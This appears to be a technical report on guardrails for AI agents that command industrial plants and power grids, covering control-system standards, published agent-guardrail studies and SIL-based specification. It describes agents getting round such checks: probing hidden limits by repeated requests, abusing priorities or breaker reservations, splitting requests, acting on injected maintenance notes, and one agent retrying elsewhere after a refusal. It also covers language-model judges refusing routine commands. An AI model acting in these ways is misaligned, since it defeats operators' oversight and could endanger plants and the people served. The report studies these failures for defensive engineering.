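The rule is crude. It would also reject a request to close the inlet because the incoming water was contaminated, even though a half-empty tank of clean water is clearly better than a full tank of bad water. And it depends on one level sensor, without the allowance for error or delay that a threshold against overflow needs.

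The demonstrator shows that software can carry a request through the steps of NE 178. Pakala and Diedrich don't report how many requests they tried or how many faulty ones got through, and they assume that the valves always move as commanded. Zhao and colleagues criticise the design for leaving out propagation. They also criticise it for assuming that the request server has complete knowledge of the plant, which could put confidential information at risk.

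### Handing over control for longer periods

Verification of Request treats each change as a separate event, which is awkward for software that adjusts a process every few minutes. One example is model predictive control, which simulates the process a short way ahead and chooses the settings that give the best result. NAMUR published NE 194, dated November 2024, for such software. An earlier standard on advanced process control, ISO 15746-1, did not cover the interface (ISO, 2015).

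NAMUR describes an interface built around a state machine, which is a fixed list of conditions and the permitted moves between them. The outside program goes through preparation and switch-on phases before it can write to the plant, and a switch-off phase when it stops. During preparation, a plant might check that the program's proposed setpoint is close to the current one, so that the process does not change abruptly at the handover. The interface also covers partial operation, in which the program controls some values and the control system controls the rest.

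While the program is in control, the interface checks the data in both directions. For the water tank, an engineer might configure the checks like this:

- **Limits:** the setpoint must stay between 3.0 and 4.5 metres, so a request for 6.0 fails.
- **Gradient:** the setpoint may change by at most 0.1 metres a minute, so a sudden step from 3.5 to 4.0 fails.
- **Freeze time:** the level reading must change at least once in 15 minutes. If it doesn't, the sensor has probably failed, and the program should not rely on it.

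A watchdog also monitors whether the program is still available. If the program stops, the control system switches to a fallback the engineer defined beforehand, such as the operator's last setpoint.

This resembles run-time assurance, since it has a monitor, a switch and a fallback, but the monitor only checks whether the signals look valid, not whether the fallback could still bring the plant to a safe state. Similarly, a watchdog detects a program that has stopped but not one that keeps running and gives bad answers. An AI system that sends a plausible but harmful setpoint every minute would pass all the checks above.

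NAMUR's abstract lists model predictive control, optimisation and soft sensors (programs that calculate a quantity no instrument measures) as uses of the interface. It does not mention machine learning, and there seems to be no published account of a learned controller connected through NE 194. But the abstract does not exclude one, and a setpoint has the same form whether a neural network or a conventional model calculated it.

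### Selecting a breaker before operating it

Power companies use the international standard IEC 61850 for communication between devices in a substation. It includes a specific procedure for commanding equipment such as circuit breakers. *IEC 61850 control model*, from the documentation for the control-room product WinCC OA, explains that a program can't move a switch just by writing the desired position to the protection device.

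The simplest permitted method is direct control, in which the sender issues one "operate" command. It offers no protection against two senders giving conflicting commands at the same time. Select-before-operate adds a reservation. ManualsLib's *Line distance protection REL650 2.2 IEC*, the manual for a device that protects power lines, shows the sequence for closing a breaker:

1. The control room selects the breaker and states the intended position.
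2. The device reserves the breaker for that sender and confirms the selection.
3. The control room sends the operate command.
4. The device confirms the command and starts the breaker moving.
5. The device reports the position as the breaker moves from open to closed, then reports that the command has ended and releases the reservation.

If the operate command does not arrive in time, the reservation expires. The reports in step 5 belong to a variant called "enhanced security", in which the device supervises the operation and reports whether it succeeded. NettedAutomation's *What is “Control with Enhanced Security”?* (2015) warns that the name has nothing to do with cyber security.

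The pause between selecting and operating gives a human operator a chance to notice that they have picked the wrong breaker. It does much less for an AI agent, because an agent that has wrongly decided to open breaker 12 will select breaker 12 and then open it. But a guardrail could use the pause, because the selection already identifies the breaker and the intended position. The guardrail could check both and hold back the operate command, provided the check finishes before the reservation expires.

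### Interlocks, synchronism and refusals

Before a breaker or switch moves, the device can also check the equipment around it. Interlocking blocks an operation when the positions of other switches would make it dangerous. For example, an earthing switch connects a line to the ground so that crews can work on the line. Closing the switch while the line is live would cause a short circuit, so an interlock keeps it open until other switches have isolated the line.

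A synchronism check, or synchrocheck, applies when a breaker is about to connect two live parts of a grid. The voltage in each part rises and falls 50 or 60 times a second. If the two are out of step when the breaker closes, a large current flows between them and can damage equipment. If the frequencies differ by Δ*f*, the angle between the two voltages after *t* seconds is

Δ*φ*(*t*) = Δ*φ*₀ + 360° · Δ*f* · *t*

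where Δ*φ*₀ is the angle at the start. With a difference of 0.1 hertz, the angle changes by 36 degrees every second. A breaker that takes 0.1 seconds to close adds 3.6 degrees, which an engineer can allow for. After five seconds the angle has changed by 180 degrees, so two voltages that were in step are now exactly opposed. The device therefore has to make this check just before closing. A remote guardrail that approved the command a few seconds earlier could not replace it.

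These checks are fast and don't depend on the sender's reasoning, but like checks inside a PLC, they cover only local conditions. So an AI agent could black out a district with a series of operations that every interlock allowed.

When a device refuses a command, it can give a coded reason. The REL650 list on ManualsLib includes "Blocked-by-interlocking", "Blocked-by-synchrocheck", "No-access-authority" and "Locked-by-other-client". Software can handle codes more easily than free text. An AI system can wait if it receives "Locked-by-other-client", but should stop and call a person if it receives "No-access-authority".

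Support for the codes varies. ManualsLib's *IEC 61850 Profile for F650*, for another device, marks the interlocking and synchrocheck codes "N", which could mean that the device lacks the checks or only the codes. Engineers also disagree about what the codes mean. In UCAIug's *Support #676*, a thread on a users' group's site, someone asked which code to use when low insulating-gas pressure blocks a breaker. The reply suggested code 9, which is the general "Blocked-by-process" on the REL650's list. This code doesn't let the sender distinguish a gas leak from other equipment problems.

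The standard also lets the sender influence the checks, because a command's "Check" parameter can specify which ones the device should perform first. According to the WinCC OA documentation, a device that does not support the parameter ignores it and handles the request. Letting the sender specify checks is reasonable when the sender is a control-room program that trained engineers configured. When the sender is an AI agent, the utility should set the checks in the device or in a gateway, so that the agent cannot leave one out.

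Each command also includes a category and an identifier for its origin. The categories distinguish operators from automatic functions, and commands from the switchgear bay, the station and a remote centre. None of them is for AI, so an AI agent would presumably share the "automatic" categories with simple timers and scripts. The sending program fills in both the category and the identifier itself, so a utility that wanted tighter limits for AI-derived commands would need a more reliable label. IEC's *Communication networks and systems for power utility automation* includes guidance on giving different senders different permissions, which might be a starting point.

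### Google's data-centre cooling

Google's data-centre cooling system is an early example of an AI controller whose outputs went through two separate checks. From 2016, Google used AI to recommend settings for the fans and other cooling equipment. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that these recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by around 40%. But MediaPost's *Google Lets AI Run Data Cooling System For Search, Gmail, YouTube* reports that carrying them out took too much operator effort and supervision.

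*Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) announced in August 2018 that the AI was now controlling data center cooling directly. Cooling Post reports that the system took readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the system chose the one that used the least energy within its safety constraints.

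Google's AI system for controlling data centres estimated its confidence in each possible action and dropped those with low scores, according to 9to5Google. It then compared the remaining actions with a list of constraints from the data-centre operators. The cloud service sent its instructions to the data centre, where the local control system checked them against its own constraints before carrying them out. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and DataCentreNews UK reports that Google also deliberately limited the system.

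The local check is more important than the cloud check. If an intruder or a software fault had corrupted the cloud service, the service might have skipped its own check, but the local system would still have applied its limits. The two checks were probably less independent in which hazards they covered. If the operators set both lists and overlooked a hazard, neither check would have caught it.

Google's arrangement suggests that a company can run AI in a closed loop behind conventional limits and find it worthwhile. The energy savings don't measure safety, though, or show how often the local system rejected an action. Cooling is also a favourable case, because temperatures change slowly enough for a five-minute cycle and the AI chose among known adjustments to known equipment. An agent that writes its own commands for a power grid could go wrong in far more ways.

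### Assumptions about the sender

All these systems were designed mainly for operators and conventional software, and a language-model agent may not behave like either. The clearest example is authentication, where a password or certificate establishes which account sent a command. For conventional software, this is fairly good evidence of what the sender will do, because a program behaves much the same from day to day. But an AI agent can keep the same certificate and behave quite differently after reading a maintenance note in which an attacker has planted instructions.

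The Aachen system exempts an optimization program on the local device from authentication and authorization, because only the manager of the verification system can install a new version. Control over installation may be an acceptable reason to trust a fixed algorithm, but it would be a poor reason to trust an AI agent, whose behavior can change without a new installation.

The designs also seem to expect a sender to accept a refusal or pass it to a person. An agent with a goal may try elsewhere, as the OpenAI agent did in the Medicare breach, or try again with a slightly different request. Repeated attempts can also reveal limits that the feedback omits. If a motor's maximum speed is between 700 and 1,700 revolutions per minute, an agent that halves the remaining range with each attempt can find the limit to within one revolution per minute in about ten requests, because ten halvings divide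 the range by 1,024. Each accepted attempt would also change the motor's speed. A plant could reduce this risk by suspending a sender after a few refusals.

Priorities and reservations depend on senders using them with restraint. In both German systems, the sender states the priority of its own request. An agent under pressure to finish a task might mark everything as urgent, and the Aachen queue would then put its requests ahead of more important ones. Schneider Electric's *Control Models* notes that selecting a piece of equipment in a substation prevents other devices from operating it. An agent that reselected a breaker whenever its reservation expired could keep an operator from using the breaker during an emergency, unless the utility let the operator override the reservation.

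Splitting a task into separate requests creates another gap. NE 178 requires the plant to carry out all parts of a request or none, which prevents a half-finished change to a recipe. If an agent sends the same changes as five separate requests, the plant may accept three and reject two. Agents often work in small steps and check the result of each, so this could happen without any bad intent.

Restricting the agent to a fixed list of requests deals with some of these problems by limiting what it can do. The Magdeburg tank, for example, accepts only two requests. But a utility that buys an AI agent probably wants it to handle situations that nobody listed in advance, and an engineer has to write and test a new rule for each new kind of request.

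## How do guardrails for AI agents check an action, and what do they miss?

Researchers have built guardrails for AI agents that can make requests nobody listed in advance. Most of these guardrails stop a tool call, compare it with a policy, and release or refuse it. They are fast and catch most bad calls in their developers' own tests. However, those tests used software or simulators, never real equipment. Most of the guardrails also judge the call itself rather than what it would do to a plant.

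### Holding a tool call

The language model in an agent writes a tool call, such as "set_level, tank 3, 4.5 metres", and a surrounding program called the agent framework runs the tool. Many frameworks have a hook at this point, where outside code can run before the framework continues.

Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, uses this hook for the Open Agent Passport, an open specification for authorizing each call before it runs. The passport is a signed file that lists what an agent may do and within what limits. A policy pack contains the rules for one kind of action. For each call, the software computes

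authorize(*T*, *P*, Π) → (*D*, *L*)

where *T* is the tool call, *P* the passport and Π the policy pack. *D* is the decision (allow, deny or escalate to a person) and *L* is a signed log entry. For a request to set a tank level, the steps would be:

1. Deny the call if the passport is not active.
2. Deny it if setting tank levels is not among the agent's listed capabilities.
3. Look up the policy pack for that capability, and deny the call if there is none.
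4. Deny it if the passport's level of identity verification is too low for the pack.
5. Compare the arguments with each rule, such as a maximum of 4.5 metres, and deny the call if it breaks one.
6. Escalate the call if the passport requires approval. Otherwise allow it.

The rules contain only comparisons and list lookups, so the same inputs always give the same decision. A water utility would have to write its own pack, because the 21 published ones cover payments, files, code, messages and similar office tasks. The reference software does not yet implement escalation.

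The Passport fails closed, refusing an action if the policy is missing. By default, the guardrail in *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) allows an unfamiliar action if no rule matches and no risk pattern appears, though the operator can change this setting. That default may suit a programmer's laptop, where most commands are harmless and refusals are annoying, but it is hard to justify in a plant, where an unfamiliar command is a good reason to stop and ask.

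Both systems depend on the framework calling the hook every time. He and Yu's Sovereign Agentic Loops relies less on the framework. In their prototype, OpenKedge, only the guardrail holds credentials that can change the cloud system, and it issues a short-lived credential for each approved action. An agent that bypassed the check would have no credential to use. *aiAuthZ* (2026) also moves the check off the agent's machine and leaves no secrets there. This arrangement seems better for infrastructure because it doesn't rely on the agent's own software to call the check. Attackers can target the guardrail too, so a utility has to protect it at least as carefully as the equipment behind it.

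### Four kinds of judge

The decision point can use fixed rules, a trained classifier, a language model or a person. The software times below are rough ranges from the papers discussed in this section. The times for people are estimates, because none of these papers timed a human approver.

| Judge | Time per decision | Predictability | Characteristic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | About 1 to 200 milliseconds | Same inputs, same decision | Misses what the rule writer did not foresee |
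| Trained classifier or other learned model | About 5 to 200 milliseconds | Usually repeatable, but depends on the training data | Unreliable on unfamiliar cases; many false alarms when strict |
| Language model | About 1 to 4 seconds | Can vary between identical runs | Refuses routine actions when it lacks context |
| Human approver | Seconds to hours | Varies with the person and the workload | Approves by habit, or answers too late |

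### Fixed rules

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and an enforcement step. In the paper's example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the enforcement step is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined action, or tell the language model to reconsider. A water utility could write a rule that triggers on "start pump", checks whether the pump is under maintenance, and stops the agent if it is.

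The researchers tested AgentSpec on 750 risky programming instructions in 25 categories, using rules they wrote by hand for those categories. The agent tried to run 422 programs, but 58 of these lacked the fault the instruction asked for. The rules flagged 333 of the other 364, or 91%. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them (a different 58) harmless, about one in six. All the instructions were meant to be risky, so the test doesn't show how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

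The other two tests simulated physical control. A household robot without the rules completed 79% of the tasks that involved breaking or dropping things and 69% of those that damaged property. With the rules, it completed no hazardous task in any of the ten categories, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 59% to 54%. In simulated driving, the rules prevented violations in all eight scenarios. The researchers knew the hazards when they wrote the rules, so the tests mainly show that the language can express the right rule and that the software will apply it.

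Writing the rules takes the most work, so Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write them. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code, 71% of the household hazards, and five of the eight driving violations. One rule banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Another made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle was within five metres. An engineer could use rules like these as a first draft but would need to check them.

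Checking a condition took an average of 2.83 milliseconds for code and 1.11 milliseconds for the robot. The Open Agent Passport took a median of 53 milliseconds as a cloud service, not counting the network trip, and 174 milliseconds when it ran locally. None of these delays would matter for a tank setpoint.

The Passport's best-known result comes from a game in which people tried to persuade an AI banking agent to send them money. At the easiest level, with a permissive policy, players won 588 of 788 attempts. At the hardest level, with a restrictive policy and a $5,000 prize, they won none of 879 attempts. Uchibeke, founder of the company that develops the software, concludes that the policy, not the model, determined the outcome.

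In the game, persuading the model was not enough to get a transfer past the hook. But the paper describes the restrictive policy in two ways. In one description, the policy has "zero capabilities" and a limit of $0, so it would block every transfer, including thefts. In the other, it allows transfers to listed recipients within limits. The paper does not report how many legitimate transfers the policy let through, so the 0% figure is weak evidence of how well the rules distinguish good calls from bad ones. A follow-up, *APort Vault* (2026), extends the test to 14 models from eight labs and counts executed changes instead of refusals, but it also concerns payments.

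### Learned judges

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples which actions to block. It can catch cases that no rule covers, but these papers contain little direct evidence on agents' actions. Yang planned to compare AgentTrust with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, but could not reach the service that hosted it. Yang also notes that Llama Guard was built to moderate text, so whether it flags a destructive command depends on the surrounding words.

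Wang, Poskitt, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, report more useful numbers for a different kind of learned judge. ProbGuard, earlier called Pro2Guard, estimates the probability that an agent will stay safe from its current state onward. An engineer first chooses some yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. The software then records the agent at work and counts how often it moves from one state to another. The estimated probability of moving from state *i* to state *j* is

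(*n*ᵢⱼ + 1) / (*n*ᵢ + *k*ᵢ)

where *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from *i* to *j*, *n*ᵢ is the number of all moves from *i*, and *k*ᵢ is the number of states that can follow *i*. Adding 1 prevents the software from treating a move as impossible just because it never happened in the recordings.

For example, suppose a tank is nearly full and its inlet is open. In the next minute, the agent has a 70% chance of closing the inlet and finishing the task, a 20% chance of changing nothing, and a 10% chance of letting the tank overflow. If *p* is the probability of an eventual overflow, then

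*p* = 0.1 + 0.2*p*, so *p* = 0.125

The agent has an 87.5% chance of staying safe. A guardrail that requires at least a 90% chance would intervene now, while a rule that just detects overflows would not intervene until one occurred.

ProbGuard's false-alarm rate and warning time depend heavily on its threshold. In seven simulated driving scenarios, it warned of every violation before it happened. With a threshold of 30%, it raised no false alarms on a separate set of safe drives, but three of the seven average warning times were under a second. With a threshold of 50%, the false-alarm rate was 75%. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold of 70%, but at that setting ProbGuard also flagged every safe drive, so its warnings had little predictive value.

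The household tests had a similar trade-off. Without ProbGuard, the simulated robot behaved unsafely in 41% of tasks and completed 59%. When ProbGuard halted the robot at a threshold of 90%, unsafe behavior fell to 2.6%, but the robot completed only 10% of its tasks. A milder setting, which added a warning to the model's prompt instead, reduced unsafe behavior to 14% and completion to 48%. The model could still act against the warning, so this setting has no enforcement point.

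When the software had calculated the probabilities in advance, the delay was about 100 milliseconds in the driving tests and under 50 in the household tests. Each model was learned from only 30 recorded runs. ProbGuard's statistical guarantee requires at least 185, so it doesn't cover these models. A water works also has few recorded overflows to learn from, so its engineers would probably need a simulator, and the estimates would be only as good as that simulator.

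### Language models as judges

Unlike a text pattern, a language model can take into account the purpose and context of an action. Yang compared several judges on 300 software actions, such as deleting files and sending data over a network. In the table, a false alarm is any verdict other than "allow" on a safe action. A miss is an action that the guardrail let through but should have blocked.

| Judge | False alarms | Misses | Median time |
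|---|---|---|---|
| 50 simple text patterns | 0.0% | 88.4% | 0.05 ms |
| AgentTrust's rules | 2.3% | 5.4% | 1.72 ms |
| DeepSeek-V3, a language model | 7.5% | 2.3% | 1,345 ms |
| AgentTrust's rules plus DeepSeek-V3 | 9.0% | 0.8% | 1,461 ms |
| NeMo Guardrails, using DeepSeek-V3 | 96.2% | 0.0% | 3,558 ms |

Yang describes the rules as better than the language model on every measure, but in the table, the model missed fewer than half as many dangerous actions as the rules did. The combined system blocks any action that the rules block. Otherwise, it also runs the model and applies the stricter of the two verdicts. This combination may be worth its extra false alarms at a plant where one bad command could do lasting damage.

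In the last row, NeMo Guardrails used the same language model as the guardrails in the two rows above it, but with a different prompt and framework, and it stopped nearly every safe action. A buyer can therefore predict little about a guardrail's behavior from its language model alone.

DeepSeek-V3 tended to object to routine commands because it lacked information about the site, such as whether a server was for testing or for customers. The version used was from December 2024, so current models may well do better. Yang wrote the scenarios, the correct answers and the rules, so the results probably favour the rules.

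A second set of 630 scenarios has a similar weakness, because Yang added rules for some scenarios the system had missed and kept those scenarios in the test. The rules missed 6.4% of the dangerous actions in this set, and 15.7% without a component that rewrites disguised commands in plain form. A setpoint is harder to disguise because it is a number in a known field.

### Human approvers

A person can notice things that nobody put into a rule, such as a crew working near a pump, so several of these guardrails can pass a decision to someone. But their papers offer almost no evidence on how well people make these decisions. Wang and colleagues say only that the delay depends on how quickly the user responds. They inspected the 333 flagged programs themselves, which is the closest they came to a test, but they were experts who could take their time.

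Operators could get into the habit of approving flagged calls without reading them, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 harmless calls and one dangerous call a day. If AgentTrust's rules had the same error rates as in the table, and every flagged call went to an operator, the operator would receive about 23 harmless calls and probably the dangerous one. An operator who approved them all without reading them would be right 23 times out of 24. With the language model added, the operator would receive about 90 harmless calls, which would take an hour and a half to review at a minute each.

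An operator in this position learns that the answer is nearly always yes. The log won't show whether the operator is approving requests out of habit, because careful and automatic approvals leave the same entry. Uchibeke cites guidance from the chip maker NVIDIA that each dangerous action should require fresh confirmation from the user. This prevents one early approval from covering later actions, but it also increases the number of requests. A utility could occasionally send its operators deliberately bad requests and count how many they approve.

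Time also limits human approval. In the tank from the earlier calculation, the level can rise by 0.01 metres a second, and the inlet must shut at 4.75 metres. If an agent asks to shut the inlet at 4.5 metres, the operator may have only 25 seconds to answer. A request to open the inlet of a half-full tank can safely wait. Human approval therefore suits actions that can safely be delayed. For other actions, the plant needs a fallback that acts when nobody answers. ProbGuard's shortest warnings, at a few tenths of a second or less, would be too short for a person to act on.

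### From the action to its effect

A call can be permitted and still do harm. Let *f*(*x*, *a*) be the state that results from action *a* in state *x*, and let *S* be the safe set, the states from which the plant can go on obeying its limits. The action is safe if

*f*(*x*, *a*) ∈ *S*

A rule that checks only the function name and its arguments takes into account the action *a* but not the state *x*. It can guarantee safety only if it blocks every action that isn't safe from all states in *S*, which may leave very few actions.

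Suppose valves A and B both supply a hospital, and either is enough on its own. A rule that checks only the call must either forbid every request to close a valve, which makes maintenance impossible, or permit them all, which can cut off the hospital. An agent might make two requests that each look harmless, closing A on Monday because of a leak and B on Tuesday for an inspection.

The guardrail could prevent this by checking the position of B before it lets anyone close A. It would also have to handle such requests one at a time. Otherwise, if two agents asked to close A and B at the same moment, it could approve both because each valve was still open when it checked.

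The Open Agent Passport checks each call separately, and Uchibeke acknowledges that it can miss harmful sequences and the side effects of permitted calls. A draft of the next version keeps running totals, which would catch a large payment split into small ones but not the problem with the two valves. AgentSpec's conditions can use the current state and the agent's earlier actions, so an engineer could write the valve rule in it, but only if they had already thought of the danger. ProbGuard estimates what could happen next, but the estimate leaves out valve B unless the engineer included a question about it.

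AgentTrust has a detector for seven harmful sequences, such as reading a sensitive file, encoding it and sending it elsewhere. When Yang switched the detector off, the results on both test sets did not change. Both sets test each action on its own, so the detector had no sequences to find, and its value is still unknown.

He and Yu make the strongest claim to have dealt with this problem. They criticise earlier guardrails for offering no guarantees about the effects of actions. Their system checks each action against policy and also compares the agent's stated reason with current measurements. For example, if an agent tries to shut down a server because its processor is overloaded, the guardrail blocks the shutdown if the measured load is only 15%.

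This check catches an agent that acts on a false belief, but it misses a harmful action taken for a true reason. For example, an agent might start a pump because pressure in the mains really is low, while the pump's outlet valve is shut for repairs. Both checks would pass unless a policy covers that valve.

The formal guarantee doesn't cover an action's effects either. He and Yu prove that the system executes an action only if the evaluation approved it, so an approved action that floods a site would still satisfy the theorem. They also assume that the guardrail has all the information needed to judge whether an action is correct and safe, but getting that information is much of the difficulty in a plant.

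He and Yu tested the system on 10,000 simulated cloud operations that they had put together themselves, 7,500 routine and 2,500 unsafe. It blocked every unsafe operation and executed every routine one. This perfect result suggests that the cases were fairly clear-cut. Every unsafe operation that got past the policies had a reason that contradicted the measurements, which is what the second check looks for. They don't report any cases in which the action was permitted, the reason was true and the effect was harmful. The test supports their claim that a guardrail can check live state quickly, since comparing reasons with measurements took only 2.3 milliseconds, but it doesn't show that the system closes the gap between an action and its effect.

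Closing that gap would require a model of *f*, which raises the same difficulties that run-time assurance has with a large grid. For now, it is probably best to check the agent's permissions at the tool call and check the plant's condition as close to the equipment as possible. The Magdeburg tank, for example, checks its own water level before closing a valve.

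## What must the specification of a guardrail state?

A guardrail's specification should start from the harmful event it must prevent, such as a tank overflowing. Engineers can then work out which commands could cause an overflow, what the guardrail must measure and how quickly it must act. Nobody can test a rule such as "block risky commands", because it leaves open which harm makes a command risky.

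Process engineers already write a similar document for safety instrumented systems. The first edition of IEC 61511-1, the process industry's standard for these systems, lists 27 items that the document must contain, including the safe state, the response time and the highest acceptable rate of false trips (IEC, 2003). A second edition replaced it in 2016, and IEC still sells that edition, with an amendment from 2017 (IEC, 2026).

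### A specification for one tank

Suppose that an AI agent at a water works manages the tank from the earlier calculations, which has an area of 10 square metres and overflows at 5.0 metres. A safety instrumented system shuts the inlet at 4.8 metres. A specification for the guardrail could have nine items:

| Item | Entry for the tank |
|---|---|
| Event to prevent | Water rises above 5.0 metres and floods a pump room where people work |
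| Constraint | No inflow on an AI command when the level reading is 4.5 metres or more |
| Commands covered | Every AI command that can raise the level: setpoints, inlet and outlet valves, pumps, switching the PLC to manual. No AI changes to the PLC's program |
| Data needed | Level to within 0.05 metres, at most 2 seconds old, from a sensor that the AI agent does not use; position of the inlet valve |
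| Time allowed | 1 second for the decision; 20 seconds in all from the reading to a shut inlet |
| Safe state | Inlet shut, for at most 29 minutes |
| Reliability | Fails on at most 4 in 100 hazardous commands; wrongly blocks at most one command a week |
| Override | By the shift supervisor only, for up to 30 minutes, with an alarm throughout |
| Changes | Review before any change to the limits, the guardrail's software or the AI model |

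The 4.5-metre constraint keeps the guardrail from setting off the safety system. It is 4.8 metres minus the earlier allowances for delay (0.2 metres) and for the guardrail's sensor (0.05 metres), and minus another 0.05 metres because the safety system's own sensor may read too high.

The list of commands has no counterpart in IEC's 27 items, because a safety instrumented system responds to the water level whatever caused it. A guardrail needs the list, and it is easy to leave a command out. For example, an agent that can't raise the setpoint can still overfill the tank by closing the outlet, or by switching the PLC to manual while the inlet is open.

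The safe state has a time limit because a shut inlet protects only against overflow. If the town draws 0.02 cubic metres a second, the level falls by 0.002 metres a second. It would drop from 4.5 metres to a minimum of 1 metre in 3.5 / 0.002 = 1,750 seconds, or about 29 minutes. An operator must take over before then. IEC also asks for any states that are safe individually but create a new hazard together, such as several vessels venting into one flare. At a water works, shutting the inlets of three tanks at once might raise the pressure in the main that feeds them.

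Specifications need a limit on false blocks too, or a designer could meet the reliability target by blocking everything. If the agent sends 10,000 commands a year, one false block a week is about 0.5% of them. AgentTrust's rules have a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, so they would interrupt about 230.

The entry on changes covers changes to the AI model, even though run-time assurance is meant to let engineers change the controller without a new verification. The reliability this guardrail needs depends on how often the AI issues a hazardous command, and a new model may do so more often. Under IEC 61511, the owner must document, review and approve every change to a safety instrumented system other than a like-for-like replacement. A new version of an AI model is hardly a like-for-like replacement, so it would be sensible to follow the same procedure.

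### From tolerable risk to a failure limit

The figure of 4 in 100 comes from functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with whether protective systems work when needed. Its general standard is IEC 61508, and IEC 61511 applies the same ideas to process plants. A water utility could borrow from IEC 61511. A grid operator would probably use IEC 61508, which also covers fields without their own standard.

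Both standards use the concept of a demand. *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* (Lundteigen and Rausand) describes demands as events to which a safety instrumented system must respond to bring the equipment to a safe state. For a guardrail, a demand is a hazardous command. The thousands of harmless commands it also checks are not demands. This stretches the term a little, since the standards mainly concern pressures, levels and temperatures, but it seems a fair reading. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) notes that IEC 61511 never formally defines a demand, and interprets it as a predefined process state or event that requires a response.

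A protective function operates in low-demand mode if demands come no more than once a year, and in high-demand mode if they come more often. In continuous mode, the function keeps the process safe as part of normal operation. The standards grade functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, and each level stands for a tenfold reduction in failures:

| SIL | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
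|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Low-demand functions use the middle column and continuous ones the right-hand column.

Suppose that the agent sends 10,000 commands a year and that 1 in 20,000 is hazardous. That gives 10,000 / 20,000 = 0.5 demands a year. The utility will tolerate 0.0001 overflows a year from AI commands, or one in 10,000 years. The safety instrumented system fails on 0.005 of demands. An overflow requires a hazardous command, a guardrail that fails to stop it and a safety system that fails too, so if *p* is the guardrail's probability of failure on demand,

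0.5 × *p* × 0.005 ≤ 0.0001, so *p* ≤ 0.04

This limit is in the range for SIL 1, the least demanding level. It has to cover every way in which the guardrail can fail, and there are at least three. The guardrail can misjudge a command, with probability *m*. It can break down unnoticed, for instance when a network change lets commands go around it. If this happens λ times a year and staff test the guardrail at intervals of τ years, it will be broken for an average fraction λτ/2 of the time. Staff can also override it, for a fraction *b* of the year. Roughly, then,

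*p* = *m* + λτ/2 + *b*

With *m* = 0.02, one unnoticed breakdown every five years, monthly tests and 88 hours of override a year, *p* is 0.02 + 0.008 + 0.01 = 0.038, which just meets the target. With tests every three months, the middle term rises to 0.025 and the guardrail misses the target. An override of 350 hours, about two weeks, would use up the whole allowance even if the guardrail were otherwise perfect, so the specification limits each override to 30 minutes.

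The weakest number in the calculation is probably the assumed share of hazardous commands, 1 in 20,000. A utility would need good evidence that the AI is wrong so rarely. If the real share were 1 in 2,000, there would be 5 demands a year and *p* would have to fall to 0.004, in the range for SIL 2. IEC requires owners to compare the actual demand rate with the rate they assumed. For a guardrail, this means counting the hazardous commands it blocks, but at 0.5 a year it would take years to count enough of them for a useful comparison. Hazardous commands may also arrive in bursts. An agent that has misread the situation can send the same bad command 50 times in an afternoon, and a guardrail that lacks the rule to block it will let all 50 through.

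A missing rule is a systematic failure, meaning that it has a definite cause and persists until someone changes the design. IEC accepts that engineers usually can't quantify such failures, so a SIL also includes requirements for how they design and review the system. Most of a guardrail's misjudgements are likely to be systematic. A utility should therefore treat *m* as a rough estimate and should not take a score on a developer's test set as the probability of failure on demand.

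The tolerable frequency in this example covers only overflows that begin with an AI command. The PLC can also fail by itself, and IEC 61511 does not let designers assume fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour (about 0.09 a year) for an ordinary control system. If only the safety instrumented system protected against these failures, they would cause about 0.0004 overflows a year, four times the frequency tolerated for those that begin with an AI command. The utility would need a further layer against PLC failures, such as an overflow pipe, which would also help against bad AI commands.

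### When the AI sends millions of commands

An agent that sends 2 million commands a year, or about one every 16 seconds, places 100 demands a year on the guardrail if the same share of commands is hazardous. That is far into high-demand mode, for which IEC 61508 sets the limit as a rate of dangerous failures per hour. IEC 61511 permits either measure in this mode and, as Lundteigen and colleagues point out, gives no guidance on choosing between them.

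The same guardrail needs SIL 1 or SIL 3, depending on which column of the table is used. The safety instrumented system can handle 0.0001 / 0.005 = 0.02 missed commands a year, so the guardrail may miss one hazardous command in 50 years. Per hour, that is 0.02 / 8,760 = 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, which is SIL 1. As a share of demands, it is 0.02 / 100 = 0.0002, which is SIL 3. Lundteigen and colleagues show a similar effect for a safety valve on a gas flare. As demands rise from 2 to 20 a year, the required probability of failure on demand drops from 0.005 to 0.0005, while the required failure rate per hour stays the same.

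The hourly rate makes sense for a valve. If a valve sticks and demands arrive every few days, the next demand will find it stuck. The number of accidents then depends on how often the valve sticks, and extra demands hardly matter. A guardrail can also fail by misjudging a command while it is in perfect working order, and those failures do grow with the number of demands. With *D* demands a year and *f* unnoticed breakdowns a year, the number of missed commands is roughly

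*D* × *m* + *f*

if the first miss reveals the breakdown. An engineer who borrowed the valve formula would count only *f*. A guardrail that never broke down but misjudged 4% of hazardous commands would let 4 a year through to the safety system, which would fail to stop 0.02 of them. That is one overflow every 50 years, 200 times the tolerable frequency.

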